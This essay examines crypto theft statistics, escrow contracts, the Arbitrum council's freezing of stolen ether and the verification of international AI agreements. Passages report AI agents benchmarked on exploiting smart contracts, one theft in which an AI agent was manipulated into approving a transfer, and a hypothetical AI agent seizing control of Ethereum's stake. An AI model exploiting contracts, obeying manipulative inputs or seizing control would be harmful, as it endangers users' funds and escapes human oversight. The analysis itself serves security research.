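About 44% of the Chainalysis total came from the theft at Bybit, an exchange that holds its customers' coins, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). Thieves tricked Bybit's staff into approving a disguised change to the contract that protected its reserves. The theft shows that people who control assets can be deceived, but it is little evidence of whether two parties can rely on a contract between them. The SlowMist figure, which Unlock Blockchain reports, comes from a separate count.

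One wallet accounts for most of the difference between Global Ledger's total and the others. Without it, the total in *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026) falls to about $1.04 billion, close to Blockaid's figure. *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (The Block, 2026) compares Blockaid's figure with those from Immunefi and QuillAudits. The remaining differences could easily come from the problems Beyer lists for any such count, including whether to count two thefts as separate incidents and how to value tokens that are hard to sell.

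The causes are even harder to compare. Blockaid attributes 74% of losses to operational failures. Unchained reports that this category covers stolen passwords and keys and attacks on bridge infrastructure and back-end systems, so it includes KelpDAO. Contract flaws and all other causes make up the remaining 26% or so. Sypalo and Syrotin attribute 40% to contract exploits, a share so large that it must include either KelpDAO or Drift, a trading platform that lost $285 million after thieves compromised its signers. CertiK, which also counts scams, attributes about 12% to code vulnerabilities.

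Beyer attributes 49.6% of losses since 2022 to stolen keys, deceived staff, compromised suppliers and captured governance. That figure seems to leave out Ronin, since the category's total for 2022 is $502 million and Ronin alone lost $624 million. Including Ronin raises the share to about 58%. Audits would not have found most of these weaknesses, because auditors usually review only the source code. Of the 218 thefts, 105 hit projects that had passed at least one public audit.

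### Losses as a share of deposits

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) states that smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion. Financial services run by contracts lost $680 million to exploits in 2025, down from $2.62 billion in 2022, according to Immunefi's figures in The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). Dividing the 2025 losses by $100 billion gives a loss rate of about 0.7% a year, and dividing them by the $180 billion in assets that Immunefi says its own programmes protect gives about 0.4%. Both rates are rough, since the losses and the assets may not come from the same contracts.

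At 0.7% a year, theft would add a monthly cost of about 0.06% of the deposit, compared with 0.42% in lost interest at the rate used earlier. A player who locked up 998 for a month would lose about 0.57 to theft on average, less than the gain of 2 from cooperating, so the average risk does not make escrow unaffordable.

However, the losses fall on a few depositors, who lose almost everything, while the typical depositor loses nothing. The eight largest thefts in Beyer's data account for half of all losses. Thieves also choose their targets, and a contract that holds little is protected, like Szabo's vending machine, because breaking in isn't worth the effort. The contract for Friedman's rice holds only $1,500, including the price and both deposits, and few human thieves would spend weeks on it. But a single contract shared by a million such pairs of delegates would hold $1.5 billion.

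Some contracts have held sums of that size without being exploited. The wrapped ether contract, which exchanges ether for a tradable token, has run since 2017. Its code is about a page long, and anyone who found a suitable flaw could take the billions of dollars it holds. This is good evidence that a simple program can hold assets safely for years, but weaker evidence about contracts that judge deliveries or resolve disputes, because wrapped ether only returns what people put in and needs no oracle.

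When a less valuable contract survives, that is weaker evidence that its code is secure. Beyer cites research by Daniel Perez and Benjamin Livshits, who found that thieves had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that analysis tools had flagged as vulnerable. The money at risk was concentrated in a small number of these contracts, so many of the others may have held too little to attract thieves.

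In the thefts from The DAO, Ronin, KelpDAO and Chainflip, the blockchains' computers applied their rules correctly. Smart contracts were meant to automate this part of the enforcer's job, and the automation worked. The failures were in the rules themselves, or in the people and machines that supplied signatures and information.

### Getting the money back

A blockchain transfer is usually final, whereas a bank can sometimes cancel a payment and a court can order a thief to return money. Sypalo and Syrotin found that victims recovered something in 16 of the 224 incidents in the first half of 2026. Recovered assets amounted to 10.9% of losses, up from 4.6% a year earlier.

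Most recoveries depended on someone with the power to intervene. In three cases, the attackers accepted a payment of about 10% and returned the rest. After the Drift theft, Circle, which issues a digital dollar, declined to freeze the stolen money without an order from a court or the police. Its competitor Tether provided $127.5 million to compensate users. A security council on another blockchain froze $71 million from the KelpDAO theft.

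Chainflip contacted the police and offered the thief 10% of the stolen funds to return the rest, but Stone (2026) reports in *Chainflip Hack* that the deadline passed with no return announced. Four days later, Chainflip was still working out which users had lost money and how much, according to EconoTimes' *Chainflip Quantifies $12.6 Million Vault Theft, Treatment Terms Unpublished* (2026).

Preparation can greatly reduce the losses from an exploit. The lending service Venus detected suspicious activity 18 hours before an attack in September 2025. It paused its contracts and recovered the funds within hours. Its token holders then voted to freeze $3 million that the attacker controlled, so the attacker lost money. But anyone who can pause a contract and freeze assets could also use that power against an honest party.

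Courts would not have recovered everything either. Hackers linked to North Korea took about 59% of the money stolen in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures cited in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025). Blockaid puts their share in the first half of 2026 at about 55%. Foreign police cannot easily arrest thieves whom a government protects, so a contract between two honest delegates also has to withstand attack by a state that is not a party to it.

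### AI agents that attack and repair contracts

AI agents have made it cheaper to look for flaws. EVMbench, a test that OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, measures how well agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* (The Paypers) reports that in February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 72.2% of the attacks, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5, a model about six months older. The attack test used only 24 flaws, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. The best scores were lower for finding flaws (45.6%) and repairing them (41.5%). OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the test and found that at least four flaws labelled as high severity could not be exploited in practice.

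*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 541 real thefts by having them attack copies of the blockchains as they stood just before each theft. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, identified both the faulty function and the type of flaw in 37.5% of cases. When told where the flaw was, it took an average of 43.7% of what the real thief had taken. Across 200 cases, it took $57.4 million in simulated thefts, at a cost of about $480. Results on older cases may overstate the agents' ability, because the models could have read about those thefts during training. Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.3% of the flaws in cases from before 2025 and 20.9% in later ones.

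Anthropic has since reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, outperformed every other model it evaluated on an updated test of smart contract exploitation.

At these prices, even contracts as small as the rice contract may be worth attacking. Finding a flaw cost about $1.30 per contract and exploiting it cost $2.39, or $3.69 in total. If the success rates for the two steps can be multiplied, an attack on a flawed contract holding $1,500 would bring in about $246 on average. A thief who tried contracts at random would then profit if more than about one in 67 had such a flaw.

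Repairing contracts was harder than attacking them. A successful repair had to stop the original theft while letting legitimate transactions through, and the agent running GPT-5.5 did this in 23.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs kept the contract usable. A repair that makes an escrow contract unusable could trap everyone's deposits.

Many contracts cannot be repaired. Only 153 of the 541 had a design that lets somebody replace the code after launch. Two delegates may prefer a contract that nobody can change, because neither side can then rewrite the terms. But if a better model finds a flaw five years later, they can only withdraw their money before a thief exploits it, and an escrow contract may not let them.

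Defenders also have to find every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a contract has five flaws and each side has an independent 45.6% chance of finding each. The defender finds all five about 2% of the time, and the attacker finds at least one about 95% of the time. This overstates the defender's disadvantage if both sides use the same model, since they would tend to find the same flaws and the defender can look first. Cheaper formal proofs would also help defenders, but mainly against faulty code. Thieves could still attack keys and oracles.

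Far more capable AI agents could guard keys better than people do. They would not fall for a fake recruiter on LinkedIn, and they could have acted on Chainflip's first warning in time to save the second vault. But attackers would also be faster, and agents can be deceived in ways that people are not. In the first half of 2026, Blockaid recorded the first reported theft in which someone manipulated an AI agent into approving an unauthorised transaction, which cost a service called Bankr $216,000. If 150 validators all used the same AI model to decide what to sign, a message that fooled one would probably fool them all.

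## Who controls a blockchain that enforces contracts

After the thefts from The DAO and KelpDAO, people moved stolen ether without the thieves' signatures. Who has this power and what limits it determine how far two delegates with a deposit in escrow can rely on a smart contract.

### How the computers agree

Trust in every smart contract depends on consensus, the procedure by which a blockchain's computers agree on one history. In Bitcoin, computers called miners race to solve a puzzle, and the winner proposes the next block of transactions. The others accept the valid history that took the most computing work. A miner with more than half of the computing power can outpace everyone else and reverse recent payments or keep chosen transactions out.

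Ethereum has used deposits since 2022. Anyone who locks up at least 32 ether can run a validator. Every 12 seconds, the software picks one validator at random to propose a block, and the others vote in turns, with votes weighted by stake. A block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have backed it. An attacker's powers grow with its share:

| Share of Ethereum's stake | What the attacker can do |
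|---|---|
| More than one third | Stop new blocks from becoming final |
| More than one half | Decide which blocks the others build on, and so exclude any transaction |
| More than two thirds | Make any valid block final alone |

None of these shares lets an attacker spend somebody else's coins, because users' own computers check every signature and reject a block that contains a false one. But an attacker who can exclude transactions can defeat escrow. In the atomic swap described earlier, B must collect A's coins before a deadline. If A controls most of the stake on that blockchain, A can keep B's transaction out until the deadline passes, then take back its own coins and keep B's.

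Ethereum punishes some misbehaviour by "slashing", which destroys part of a validator's stake. Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if two groups, each with two thirds of the stake, vote for them. Such groups must overlap by at least one third of the stake (2/3 + 2/3 − 1), and everyone in the overlap has signed two contradictory votes. Any computer can check those signatures, so this penalty needs no oracle. If a third of the stake offends at about the same time, the offenders lose their entire stake.

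Slashing does not work against exclusion. A validator that ignores B's transaction looks the same as one that never received it, so the deviation is undetectable. An attacker with a majority can also keep evidence of other offences out of its blocks. The penalty cannot exceed the stake, so it has the same limit as any other deposit.

### Where control gathers

The Nakamoto coefficient, a common measure of concentration, is the smallest number of separate parties whose combined share is large enough to disrupt the system. Bitcoin's was three in 2025. Bitcoin miners combine their work in pools, whose operators usually choose which transactions go into a block. Foundry's pool found roughly 30% of blocks, AntPool's a little under 20% and ViaBTC's more than 10%. Miners can switch pools within minutes, though, and many left the pool GHash.io in 2014 when it approached half of Bitcoin's mining power.

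Ethereum's coefficient depends on what counts as one party. Lido, a service that stakes ether for its users, had about a quarter of the stake in 2025, and the exchange Coinbase reported 11.4% that March. Together they held more than one third, so the coefficient is two if each counts as one party. But Lido divides its stake among dozens of companies that run the validators. Counting those companies separately gives a much higher coefficient, which better measures how many firms would have to conspire. The lower coefficient is more relevant if an attacker takes over Lido's own contracts.

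Stake is only one place where control can gather:

- **Block builders.** Most validators buy ready-made blocks from specialists. For two weeks in October 2024, two builders assembled almost 89% of Ethereum's blocks.
- **Client software.** In December 2025, a bug in one program that validators use, Prysm, cut participation in voting to about 75%. A similar bug in a program with more than a third of the stake would have stopped blocks from becoming final.
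- **Cloud hosting.** In November 2022, the hosting company Hetzner shut out validators of another blockchain, Solana, and about a fifth of its stake went offline.

These shares show who could disrupt the ledger by carrying out its normal procedures or refusing to. The two best-known recoveries of stolen money relied instead on the power to change the rules.

### The exception of 2016

The DAO's rules delayed withdrawals from new funds by several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about the theft. Developers first proposed that miners ignore transactions involving the stolen ether, but dropped the plan after researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. They then wrote a version of Ethereum's software with a single exception to its rules. At block 1,920,000, the ether in The DAO and its offshoots would move to a new contract, where investors could collect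 it, though the ledger would still record the theft.

Each miner, exchange and user decided whether to run this version, since nobody could impose it, and on 20 July 2016 most of them switched. Dissenters kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. Anyone who held ether before the split now held the same amount on both blockchains, and the attacker kept the stolen coins on the old one. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) notes that the version with the forced transfer kept the name Ethereum and attracted far more users.

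The dissenters were free to leave, but their chain, Ethereum Classic, was a weaker enforcer. It had so little computing power that in August 2020 an attacker rented a majority of that power for around $200,000 and reversed payments worth about $5.6 million, according to the analysis firm Bitquery.

### Moving ether without the key

The KelpDAO attacker left 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, on Arbitrum, a blockchain that processes transactions separately from Ethereum and periodically records the results there. Contracts on Ethereum define Arbitrum's rules. A Security Council of 12 people, elected by holders of Arbitrum's ARB token, can change those contracts immediately if nine members sign.

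On the night of 20 April 2026, New York time, the council used this power in a single Ethereum transaction. *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), its own account, describes three steps:

1. It changed the contract that passes messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that could send a message in somebody else's name.
2. It sent a message in the attacker's name, transferring the ether to an address that only a vote of ARB holders could unlock.
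3. It restored the original contract.

The council said it had acted with input from law enforcement about the attacker's identity, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). One member, Griff Green, spoke of "countless hours" of technical, practical, ethical and political debate. ForkLog's *Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ETH amid probe into Kelp hack* (2026) reports that nine of the 12 members backed the freeze. Approval required at least nine votes.

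On 25 April, the software company Aave Labs, KelpDAO and others proposed using the ether to compensate victims of the theft. ARB holders approved this overwhelmingly in a preliminary vote. But on 1 May, with a federal court's permission, a lawyer for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea posted a restraining notice on Arbitrum's public forum. It was addressed to "Arbitrum DAO", the collective of ARB holders. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, listed three judgments totalling about $877 million before interest, and warned that disobeying the notice was punishable as contempt of court. The creditors argued that North Korean hackers had carried out the theft, so the ether was North Korean property.

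Aave's founder replied that "a thief does not own what he steals", according to The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze*. Aave also called the link to North Korea unproven. ARB holders had reason to worry about voting, because the lawsuit treated the DAO as a general partnership, whose members can be personally liable. Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70m ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* warned that members could face unlimited liability if the DAO moved the ether before the court ruled.

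On 8 May, Judge Margaret Garnett allowed a binding vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave's American company, Aave LLC. The order protected everyone who voted or took part in the transfer, but the restraint would still apply to the ether once Aave LLC held it. yyctrader, in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, points out that the judge left open the main question of whether the creditors could claim the money. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) revised the proposal to match the order. The version that ARB holders had approved would have sent the ether to a shared wallet needing three of four signatures, while the new one named Aave LLC alone. Even if the vote passed, Aave LLC could not pay any victims without the court's permission.

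The council used the same power again on 29 October to freeze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB after a large theft from the exchange Binance. Binance asked ARB holders to return both. By 2 December, holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, just over the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). The vote was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. The stolen ARB carry voting rights and amounted to almost half of the quorum, so without the freeze the thief could have become one of Arbitrum's largest voters.

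蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance promised to cover any legal costs to the council's members, without limit and under New York law. Binance also said it would halt the process if a court restricted the transfer.

Bitcoin has no such council. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes how Binance is pursuing stolen bitcoin with orders from a court in Abu Dhabi and notices sent in Bitcoin transactions. Nobody can freeze the coins centrally, so an order can only take effect through people, such as the staff of an exchange where the thief tries to sell.

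### A committee or a sovereign

Critics of the freeze concluded that the enforcer had never left and had only become a committee. They have a strong case if one goes through an enforcer's five jobs and asks who did each of them after the KelpDAO theft:

| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Recording the terms | Contracts on Ethereum and Arbitrum |
| Detecting the breach | The companies affected, with law enforcement advising on the attacker's identity |
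| Judging the case | Nine council members, then ARB holders, then a federal judge |
| Compelling performance | The council, by moving the ether, and the court, by threatening contempt |
| Protecting outsiders | The court, which heard creditors who had no say in Arbitrum's vote |

Only the first job was fully automatic. The creditors' claim may be weak, but they were outsiders whom nobody had considered until a court made everyone stop and hear them. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) cites the German jurist Carl Schmitt's definition of the sovereign as whoever "decides on the exception". By that definition, the council was sovereign on Arbitrum for one night, when nine signatures allowed it to make an exception.

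Defenders answer that the council is very different from a sovereign because its power is narrow, public, elected and open to exit, but these four claims are not equally strong. The council has broad power, although it used it narrowly in this case. Robby Greenfield, who approved of the freeze, wrote on Arbitrum's forum that the ability to act in anyone's name was not limited to recovering stolen funds. Other commenters noted that the council had published no rules for when it may intervene. The transaction became public only after it had happened. The council is elected, but votes are weighted by ARB tokens, so a delegate with a deposit on Arbitrum and no ARB has no vote.

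Exit is the best of the four arguments, but it was much stronger in 2016. People who opposed Ethereum's exception could keep using their coins under the old rules. A person whose ether Arbitrum's council moves has no such choice, because the change takes effect at once, though users who distrust the council can leave beforehand. Even on Ethereum, another split would be harder now because many contracts hold digital dollars. Their issuer owes one real dollar for each, so it could honour the tokens on only one of the two blockchains a split would create, and its choice could decide which one survives.

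The council is a third-party enforcer that answers to a stronger one, not a sovereign in Hobbes's sense, because its members could not have ignored the judge without risk to themselves. Travers Smith describes a 2023 case in which the English High Court ordered the company behind Oasis, a lending service, to use a flaw in its contracts to recover assets from an earlier theft, even though the company had not meant to have this ability. Giving a committee the power to rescue deposits therefore also gives governments people they can order to use that power.

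Two delegates who put a deposit in a contract on Arbitrum have some chance of recovering it after a theft, but nine members of Arbitrum's council, acting together, can move the deposit. On a blockchain without a council, the delegates avoid that risk but lose most of their chance of recovery.

### Electricity, cables and personal safety

Every validator needs electricity, a network connection and a secure building. In 2021, China banned Bitcoin mining, and the network's total computing power fell by about half within weeks. It recovered by the end of the year as miners moved abroad. Consensus survived the ban, but only because other states were willing to host the machines. If all the large countries enforced a ban together, miners would have far fewer places to go.

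States can also influence a blockchain without switching anything off. After the United States imposed sanctions on the service Tornado Cash in August 2022, some companies that pass blocks from builders to validators began filtering out its transactions. By November, nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks came through companies that filtered. The banned transactions still got in, usually after a delay, because the remaining validators accepted them.

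The people who hold the keys need protection too. In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and cut off part of his hand to support a ransom demand. French police freed him. The members of Arbitrum's council are publicly listed, and a gang or a government that seized nine of them could try to force their signatures. Because the members depend on the police for their safety, the contracts on Arbitrum indirectly depend on the police too.

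### If one agent acquires most of the stake

Suppose a highly capable AI agent, or its owner, wants to control Ethereum. If others have staked 36 million ether, roughly the total in late 2025, an agent that wants a share s of the new total must add 36s/(1 − s) million. At $1,579 per ether, the price CoinLab listed in early December 2026, the cost would be:

| Share wanted | Ether to add | Cost at that price |
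|---|---|---|
| One third | 18 million | $28 billion |
| One half | 36 million | $57 billion |
| Two thirds | 72 million | $114 billion |

The true cost would be much higher, since buying that much ether would drive up the price. Under rules introduced in 2025, Ethereum admits at most about 57,600 ether of new stake a day, so building even a one-third share would take ten months. Others would see the total stake rising, though the agent could spread its share over thousands of names.

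Stealing control would be faster and cheaper. Validators sign votes automatically, so they keep their keys on machines connected to the internet. An agent that found a flaw in widely used client software, like the one that apparently gave a thief Chainflip's keys, might take over a third of the stake in an afternoon without buying any ether.

The remaining defence is another exception like the one in 2016. Honest users could adopt software that deletes the attacker's stake. This would make an attack very expensive for someone who bought the stake, but not for someone who stole it. The defence is even weaker in Bitcoin, because changing the software cannot destroy the attacker's mining machines. Users could make those machines useless by switching to a different puzzle, but honest miners' specialised machines would become useless too.

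To delete the right stake, users must identify the attacker, agree on new software and still have computers to run it on. They would have to rely on argument and persuasion, with no contract to guide them, against an opponent that might be better at both. Consensus also assumes that no party is stronger than all the others combined, which resembles Hobbes's assumption of rough equality. An agent that became stronger than the others combined could control the ledger, and one that controlled the data centres and power stations could do so without buying any stake.

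## Why military force cannot be escrowed like money

Two states disputing territory might try to copy the escrow that delegates use for trade. Each would pledge part of its military strength, and a contract would confiscate the pledge of whichever state attacked. From here on, we assume that everyone can tell who attacked and that striking first brings no advantage. These assumptions remove two common causes of war and leave only the problem of commitment.

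### What makes a coin suitable for escrow

A coin on a blockchain is easy to escrow because the ledger entry is the asset. A contract can lock it completely, nobody can secretly duplicate it, and forfeiting it takes no force. Military assets compare badly:

| Asset | Is the record the asset? | Can a contract lock it completely? | Can the owner hide a duplicate? | Can a contract take it without force? |
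|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weapons | No | Only with guards or built-in locks | Yes | No |
| Factories | No | Only by stopping civilian production too | Yes, though large plants are hard to hide | No |
| Computing power | No | Partly, with locks inside the chips | Yes | A chip could disable itself, but a contract cannot hand it over |
| Knowledge | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No |

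A contract could transfer legal title to a tank, but the crew would still control it. Computing power is the closest to money in this respect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes it as easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. Knowledge is the hardest to escrow, since engineers who dismantle a weapon still know how to build another.

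War also differs from trade because a cheat may be able to take back its deposit. A seller who breaks a contract loses the deposit for good, but a state that breaks a peace agreement may win the war and then seize its deposit, the judge and the machines that run the contract. A blockchain with computers in many countries would survive the conquest of one country, but the winner could still force the loser's officials to sign the deposit back.

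### War as a commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division of them that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason states fight anyway is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep to the division. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand better terms later, so its rival may attack now to avoid having to accept them, even if it does not expect an invasion.

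Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans once it was stronger, but nobody would have believed it. Repeated play does not make such a promise credible if the loser of a war is eliminated.

Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in each of three periods. In each period, A proposes a division, and B accepts it or goes to war. In a war, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner takes everything that remains to be divided. B would win with probability 0.5 in the first period but only 0.1 from the second period on, because A is becoming stronger.

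1. If B fights at once, it gets 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4 on average.
2. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole of the first period, worth 1.
3. In the second period, B could get only 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting. A therefore has no reason to give B more than 0.1 over the last two periods.

B gets at most 1.1 from peace and 1.4 from war, so B fights. A also gets 1.4 from the war. A binding agreement to split everything equally would have given each of them 1.5, so the war leaves them 0.2 worse off in total. Both sides know all the numbers, and neither wants war for its own sake.

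Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this failure. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each side can secure by fighting in period t, and let V be the value of everything left to divide in period 1. If both sides care about the future as much as the present, bargaining breaks down when

M_A(2) − M_A(1) > V − [M_A(1) + M_B(1)].

The left side is the growth in what A can secure by fighting, and the right side is what the two sides would save by avoiding war. In the example, A's figure rises by 0.3, from 1.4 to 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7, while avoiding war saves only 3 − 2.8 = 0.2. B would fight even if it made the offers, because A would still insist on 1.7 in the last two periods, leaving B with 0.3 from those periods and 1.3 in total.

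### What a machine would have to bind

B will stay at peace only if A guarantees it at least 0.4 over the last two periods. Suppose A promises an equal split and backs the promise with a deposit. In the second period, A would get 1 by keeping the promise and 1.7 by fighting, so by the usual formula a deposit just above 0.7 should be enough.

That calculation assumes A loses the deposit whenever it attacks. If the winner of the war can recover the deposit, A loses it only if it is defeated, which happens one time in ten. The deposit would then have to exceed 0.7/0.1 = 7, more than twice the value of everything the two sides are dividing. A third country could hold the deposit, but that country would have to be able to resist A after A's victory.

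Limiting A's strength is more promising than fining A for using it. If B's chance of winning fell only to 0.25, B could secure 0.25 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.4 by fighting in the second period. A would have to offer B that much, and could keep the peace by also giving B everything at stake in the first period. A would end up with 1.6, more than the 1.4 it gets from war. Fearon notes that a rising state can therefore have a reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals make compensating gains.

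A machine commitment would therefore have to guarantee that A's military capacity stays below some level. A contract that only records how the two sides will divide the territory does not guarantee this.

### What states have used instead

Under the Treaty of Brétigny in 1360, England released the captured French king, John II, and held French princes and nobles as hostages for his ransom. John's son Louis, one of the hostages, fled in 1363. John voluntarily returned to captivity and died in London the next year, and England never collected the full ransom. England could have harmed the remaining hostages, but that would not have produced the money.

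A demilitarised zone usually leaves the territory with its owner. After the First World War, Germany kept the Rhineland but could not station troops there. When Hitler sent troops in on 7 March 1936, France and Britain protested but did not fight, and Germany kept the advantage it had gained. Demilitarisation has worked better in the Sinai Peninsula, which Egypt regained from Israel under a 1979 treaty that limits Egyptian forces there. International observers began monitoring the peninsula in 1982. They are too few to stop an army, but Israel would have time to mobilise while an army crossed the desert.

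Arms reductions can destroy the asset. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 of their own missiles, and each side inspected the other's eliminations. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a forbidden missile and withdrew in 2019, which left both free to build such missiles again. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, as Wasil, Reed and colleagues recount in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

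Dual-key weapons give each side a veto. Around 1960, sixty American Thor missiles stood in Britain. A British officer's key launched the missile, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Neither side broke the agreement, but they were allies, so the case is weak evidence about rivals. Britain controlled the surrounding territory and could probably have seized the missiles. The United States later fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons it kept abroad, partly to guard against seizure by a host country.

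The most ambitious proposal was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear materials and plants, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The American study behind the plan recommended spreading the plants among several countries, so that a state that seized those on its own soil would not gain a decisive lead. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The two governments were stuck on Hobbes's problem of who performs first while trying to create the enforcer that was supposed to solve it.

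The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan is closer to escrow. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, which it can sell to a member state whose normal supply fails. A country that breaks its inspection agreement cannot buy any. The agency can impose this penalty without force, by refusing a sale, but it has little effect on a country that can already enrich its own uranium.

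### Weapons that need both sides' keys

A modern dual-key system could use cryptography. A missile's computer might block any launch that lacked digital signatures from both A and B, and neither could forge the other's. But A could not use such a missile to defend itself against B, since B would refuse to sign. Rivals might put their shared defences against third parties under such a system. To rely on it for its own safety, each rival would have to believe that the other had no weapons it could launch alone.

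The lock also protects only the electronics. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, leave open how to build a restricted chip into a weapon so that its owner cannot replace it with an unrestricted one when war comes, and how a rival could check this without learning too much about the weapon. The chip would have trouble recognising a military use, because a drone's computer may be unable to tell dropping a package from dropping a bomb.

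A lock that the owner can eventually remove still has some value. If replacing the chips in 10,000 drones takes six months and the other side notices in the first month, it has five months to rearm. Like the desert in Sinai, the lock slows a change in strength that would otherwise be sudden.

### Chips that limit their own use

AI could itself become a source of military strength, and developing it depends on specialised chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes fitting each chip with a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This guarantee processor would report what the AI chip does, or stop it from breaking agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

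A chip that reports how it is used needs a different enclosure from one that restricts how it can be used. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), reporting only requires that nobody can tamper with many chips without leaving evidence. A guarantee about future use requires the chip to disable itself permanently before an attacker gets past the restrictions. Such a chip would be closer to a coin in escrow than any weapon is, because its owner would forfeit it without anybody having to seize it.

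Aarne and Petrie describe how states could use these chips to bind each other. The chips would accept new rules only if all or a large majority of the participating states had signed them. No state could then leave the agreement overnight. A state with its own chip factories could start making unrestricted chips, but this would take time and give others a chance to react. Alternatively, each bloc could hold the power to switch off much of the other's computing capacity. In the three-period example, B could use this power to bargain with A while A was still growing stronger.

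The guarantee depends on keeping altered chips out of the system. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a state slipped in 1,000 altered chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one. With 100, the chance would fall to about 10%. A state that wants to train a large model secretly would need many altered chips, but a single one might be enough to copy an existing model out of the system. States would also have physical access to every chip they own, and such access was enough to forge the attestations described earlier.

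Aarne and Petrie also worry about a failure that frees only one side. Suppose A finds a flaw that lets it unlock all its chips, then refuses to sign any change to the rules. A could use its full computing power while B's chips were still held to the old limits. If the chips only reported their activity, B could abandon the limits as soon as it discovered the breach. They therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases, even though such agreements are less binding. They make an exception for a breach that could bring decisive victory within hours, which they did not consider especially plausible in 2025.

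Their estimate of stability depends on how much each side wants to win. If a state values winning an AI race at no more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and defecting first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning, they find that a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep it in the agreement. But if winning is worth three times the existing balance, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing, the perceived risk has to be above about 56%.

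### Mutual monitoring

Agreements based on verification need each side to see what the other is doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing:

- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
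- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

They expect that states could evade the three technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The other three could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours sending human auditors to monitor entire laboratories.

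Data centres are easier to monitor than weapons. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as "very limited" today and "limited" after the same five years. Governments would have to reveal sensitive details of their weapons to prove they were following the rules.

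Inspectors can only inspect the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare how well different methods find hidden data centres, measuring size in H100s, an AI chip made by NVIDIA:

| Size in H100 equivalents | What an observer could see |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of this size, and a steady demand of about 10 megawatts |
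| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with nothing distinctive about its cooling |

In a test, one program for analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively hides its sites, nobody can rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. They estimate that about a million AI chips could be unaccounted for worldwide. By comparison, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would start monitoring at 16 H100s.

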